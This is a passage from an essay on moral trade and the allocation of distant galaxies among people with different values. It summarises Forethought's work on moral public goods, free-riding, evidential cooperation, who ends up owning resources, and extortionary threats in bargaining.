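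Each comparison can be right about some people. Buying someone's distant galaxies doesn't exploit her if she would still be content with a small region after understanding the numbers and having time to reflect. But if she would regret the sale, her agreement to it is as poor a guide to her values as the payments in the waterfowl survey. Since nobody needs to use the distant galaxies soon, there is time to find out whether she would regret it.

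Other participants in the debate raised problems that better information wouldn't solve. One cared about scale but thought packing galaxies with people or simulations would be worse than letting the stars burn undisturbed. This person would let a buyer have one star, but would sell more only for a credible promise to leave the rest alone. Another pointed out that the children of people who sold their claims might care about the stars and feel trapped by the deal. Letting people move between the regions, and reserving some distant systems for later generations from Earth, would reduce that problem.

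Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* suggests "firewalls" that would keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, to protect the character of ordinary life. By most standards of welfare, people in the inner shells would have worse lives, so Nardo suggests moving them outwards when they die if they would approve on reflection. But the firewalls would make it harder to settle whether the deal was fair, because people who don't know what their ancestors gave up can't judge it.

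### When both sides are linear

Trade achieves much less between people who all want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. Suppose two linear parties each own one galaxy. Working alone, each gets half the value she could get from using both galaxies. Even if they found a use for them that was ideal by both their standards, each would only double her value. To gain a hundredfold in this way, a hundred equally rich parties would need a use that was nearly ideal for all of them.

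They may not gain anything from a deal. In Tomasik's example, one side wants paperclips and the other wants staples. If the paperclip side is twice as powerful, it could accept two-thirds of the resources or fight for everything with a two-thirds chance of winning. Both options have the same expected value, so it has no reason to prefer a deal unless fighting uses up resources.

Parties who need different things can still make some trades, for instance if one wants planets for their iron and the other wants stars for their energy. They may also find what Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But the more precisely each side specifies the best use of matter, the less likely one arrangement is to come close to both ideals. Similar views can be harder to combine than different ones. Two people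 who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

### A thousandfold gain from a shared good

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a way for linear parties to gain far more. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values both uses linearly, but values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

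If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations, and each person gets a value of 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, a million galaxies go to it, and each galaxy is worth a thousandth of a unit to every person, so each person gets a value of 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by her own standards, without having become less selfish.

If N people agree to fund a shared good that each values at a fraction m of her private use, each ends up with N × m times what she would have had alone, so everyone benefits when N × m is greater than 1. In this example, any group of more than a thousand owners would gain.

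Forethought calls such goods moral public goods, because people value the existence of these goods whether or not they personally benefit. In a more detailed example, ten billion people have $100 trillion in total. Each person wants some basic goods, whose value levels off, and also values private simulations and a shared good linearly. A dollar's worth of simulations matters five billion times as much to each person as a dollar's worth of the shared good.

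| Who controls the wealth | Basic goods | Private simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost everything | nothing |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

With coordination, each dollar a person gives up adds ten billion dollars to spending on the shared good. She buys no simulations and cuts her spending on basic goods from $400 to $100. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would receive no money.

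Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste requires only a small part of what people care about to be linear, because that part dominates at large scales. The 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion for people who give most of their weight to linear but selfish wants. What these people all value then matters more than how strongly they value it, and it need not involve using the galaxies. If almost everyone slightly preferred an untouched cosmos, the same mechanism could lead them to leave space empty. Forethought mentions large nature preserves in space as a possible result and considers them worthless, but someone who values wilderness would disagree.

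People may also coordinate only within smaller groups. A nationalist who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the universal good would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people worldwide, because the smaller deal is worth ten times as much to her.

### Getting everyone to pay

Every owner would like the others to use their galaxies for the shared good while she keeps her own. If one of the million leaves the agreement, she loses a thousandth of a unit of the shared good and gains one unit of simulations. Her total rises from 1,000 to 1,000.999, but if all of them leave, each ends up with 1.

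A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, but one stubborn or confused person could block it. Forethought therefore models a contract that takes effect when 90 per cent of people sign. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their private use, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 per cent as much, the chance is about one in 100,000. Each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900, but in such a large group hardly anyone expects their own signature to decide the result.

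Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. If a person expects someone to design a contract for everyone who cares about the shared good, she can alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about it. The designer would then leave her out, and the others would contribute the resources for what she originally wanted. Everyone has the same reason to do this, so they might never agree to a contract.

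Forethought concludes that taxation is the best available solution. It favours spreading power widely, so that many people share the cost, and keeping governments that can tax citizens for goods they vote for. Millions of independent states would work poorly because none could make the others contribute. But governments also make people pay for goods they don't value, and a majority can ignore a minority's moral views. If most voters dislike some distant use of resources, they may stop a minority from devoting even its own galaxies to it.

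### Cooperation with distant agents

Another solution works without a government. In a large enough universe, many agents beyond our reach may make decisions in much the same way as we do. If someone chooses the shared good, she gets evidence that those agents choose it too, though she doesn't cause them to. Under evidential decision theory, she should count that evidence when she decides. The resulting strategy is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

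Suppose there are a million such agents with a galaxy each, and that if she chooses the shared good, each of them becomes one percentage point more likely to do the same. She can then expect 10,000 more galaxies to go to the shared good. If she values each at a thousandth of a private galaxy, they are worth ten times what she gives up. The other agents' private simulations are worthless to her unless those agents are exact copies of her or share her private values. The gain therefore depends on how many correlated agents share her wider values, compared with how many also share her private ones.

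Free-riding is no longer attractive, because her decision to keep her galaxy would be evidence that the others keep theirs. The strategy also works for a dictator, who has nobody on Earth to trade with. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰, but its authors disagree about how often agents who decide alike would have different private values. If agents who decide alike almost always have the same private values, cooperation adds little.

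The argument also works only if people count evidence about events they can't influence. A causal decision theorist considers only what her action causes, so she would fill her galaxy with simulations. And nobody knows whether these distant agents exist, or how closely their choices correlate with ours.

### Preferences for which the result fails

The thousandfold gain requires people to spend a larger share of their resources on the shared good when that spending achieves more, and many people today don't seem to do this. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give it a larger part of their income. If someone spends 95 per cent on private goods and 5 per cent on shared ones however large the multiplier is, coordination doesn't change how much they spend on the shared ones.

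For people whose private wants level off, spreading wealth can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person values a first private galaxy at 1, a second at nothing, and each galaxy spent on the shared good at a thousandth. If one person owns 1,000 galaxies, she keeps one and spends 999 on the shared good. If 100 people own ten each, they keep one each and spend 900. Coordinating doesn't help, because redirecting one of the 100 private galaxies would give the group a total of only 0.1, while its owner would lose 1.

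Forethought also tried smoother curves, including square roots and logarithms. On these, the shared good gets the most funding when many people coordinate, less when one person owns everything, and the least when many people can't coordinate. Coordination didn't reduce funding on any curve Forethought checked, but concentrated wealth sometimes led to more funding than dispersed wealth. The mechanism also makes no difference if people's values converge completely, because they will fund the same things anyway, or if they share no values at all.

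### Who ends up with the galaxies

Forethought expects linear preferences to guide most spending in the long run, partly because people with other preferences will sell. Suppose a million owners divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, so that each has 20,000, and 99 per cent of the owners value r galaxies at r/(r + 1). If one of them sells 19,000 galaxies and keeps 1,000, she loses only about 0.1 per cent of her maximum value. Better protection for her home could easily be worth more to her than that. If all these owners sell this much, the other 1 per cent end up with about 95 per cent of the galaxies.

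Attitudes to risk would have the same effect. A linear owner would exchange one secure galaxy near Earth for 20 distant ones, even if there were a 90 per cent chance that aliens had already occupied them, but a satiable owner would refuse. Over many such exchanges, linear owners would on average get more of the cosmos, while satiable owners would keep the safest parts.

This prediction is about who will control the resources and gives no reason to think that linear theories of value are true. But it means that a society where almost everyone is content with a small region could still use nearly the whole affectable universe. The prediction depends on people being willing to sell, and someone who wants distant galaxies to stay empty won't sell them to a buyer who plans to fill them.

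Satiable owners who sell most of their galaxies may also lose the power to enforce the deal and end up in a weaker bargaining position. If the buyers later want the home region too, the sellers' chance of winning a conflict could be close to zero. The sellers would be wiser to keep some means of defence, or to insist on enforcement that doesn't depend on the buyers' goodwill.

### Threats

Bargaining can also reward people for making others worse off. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering deals that had this effect. But that reply doesn't cover deliberate extortion, where the victim never offered a deal.

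In an example from Forethought, Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whatever he decides, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Nash's rule shows how much a threat can achieve without being carried out. Suppose two linear parties would both get nothing without a deal. They divide the galaxies equally. Now suppose one can credibly threaten, at no cost to herself, to make the no-deal outcome as bad for the other as owning everything would be good. If x is the victim's share, the product of the gains is

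(1 − x) × (1 + x),

which is greatest when x is zero. The threat takes everything. The same threat against the satiable side in the earlier example only lowers its share from 0.1 to 0.07 per cent, which still gives it more than 99.8 per cent of what it wants. A linear party is much easier to extort because every galaxy she might keep is one she can also give up.

People who understood the situation perfectly would reach a deal before anyone carried out a threat. But a victim may refuse on principle or doubt that the threat is serious, and an extortionist who has committed to the threat may then carry it out. Forethought considers what trade could achieve if such threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources.

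| View of value | Chance that trade leads to a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, bads subtracted from goods before it applies, bads not weighted heavily | likely |
| The same, but with bads weighted heavily | unlikely |
| Ceiling applied to goods and bads separately | unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
| No ceiling, bads not weighted heavily | uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's goals are unusually compatible |
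| No ceiling, bads weighted heavily | unlikely |

Forethought thinks that if people could prevent threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on the linear views. In a later paper on moral public goods, it sees some hope for those views, but warns that a group with shared values is easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. It doesn't expect this to leave the group worse off overall, though it could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering.

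There is little public research on how to stop threats, because discussing them may make them more likely. Forethought thinks preventing threats could be worth giving up a lot, but it isn't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would last. Someone who applies a low ceiling to goods and bads separately has the most to gain from such a system. If executed threats fill just a billionth of the reachable stars, or two trillion solar systems, with misery, she considers the future worth almost nothing. She needs only a few flourishing solar systems to get close to her ceiling for goods, so she could offer all her other galaxies to anyone able to enforce a ban on threats.
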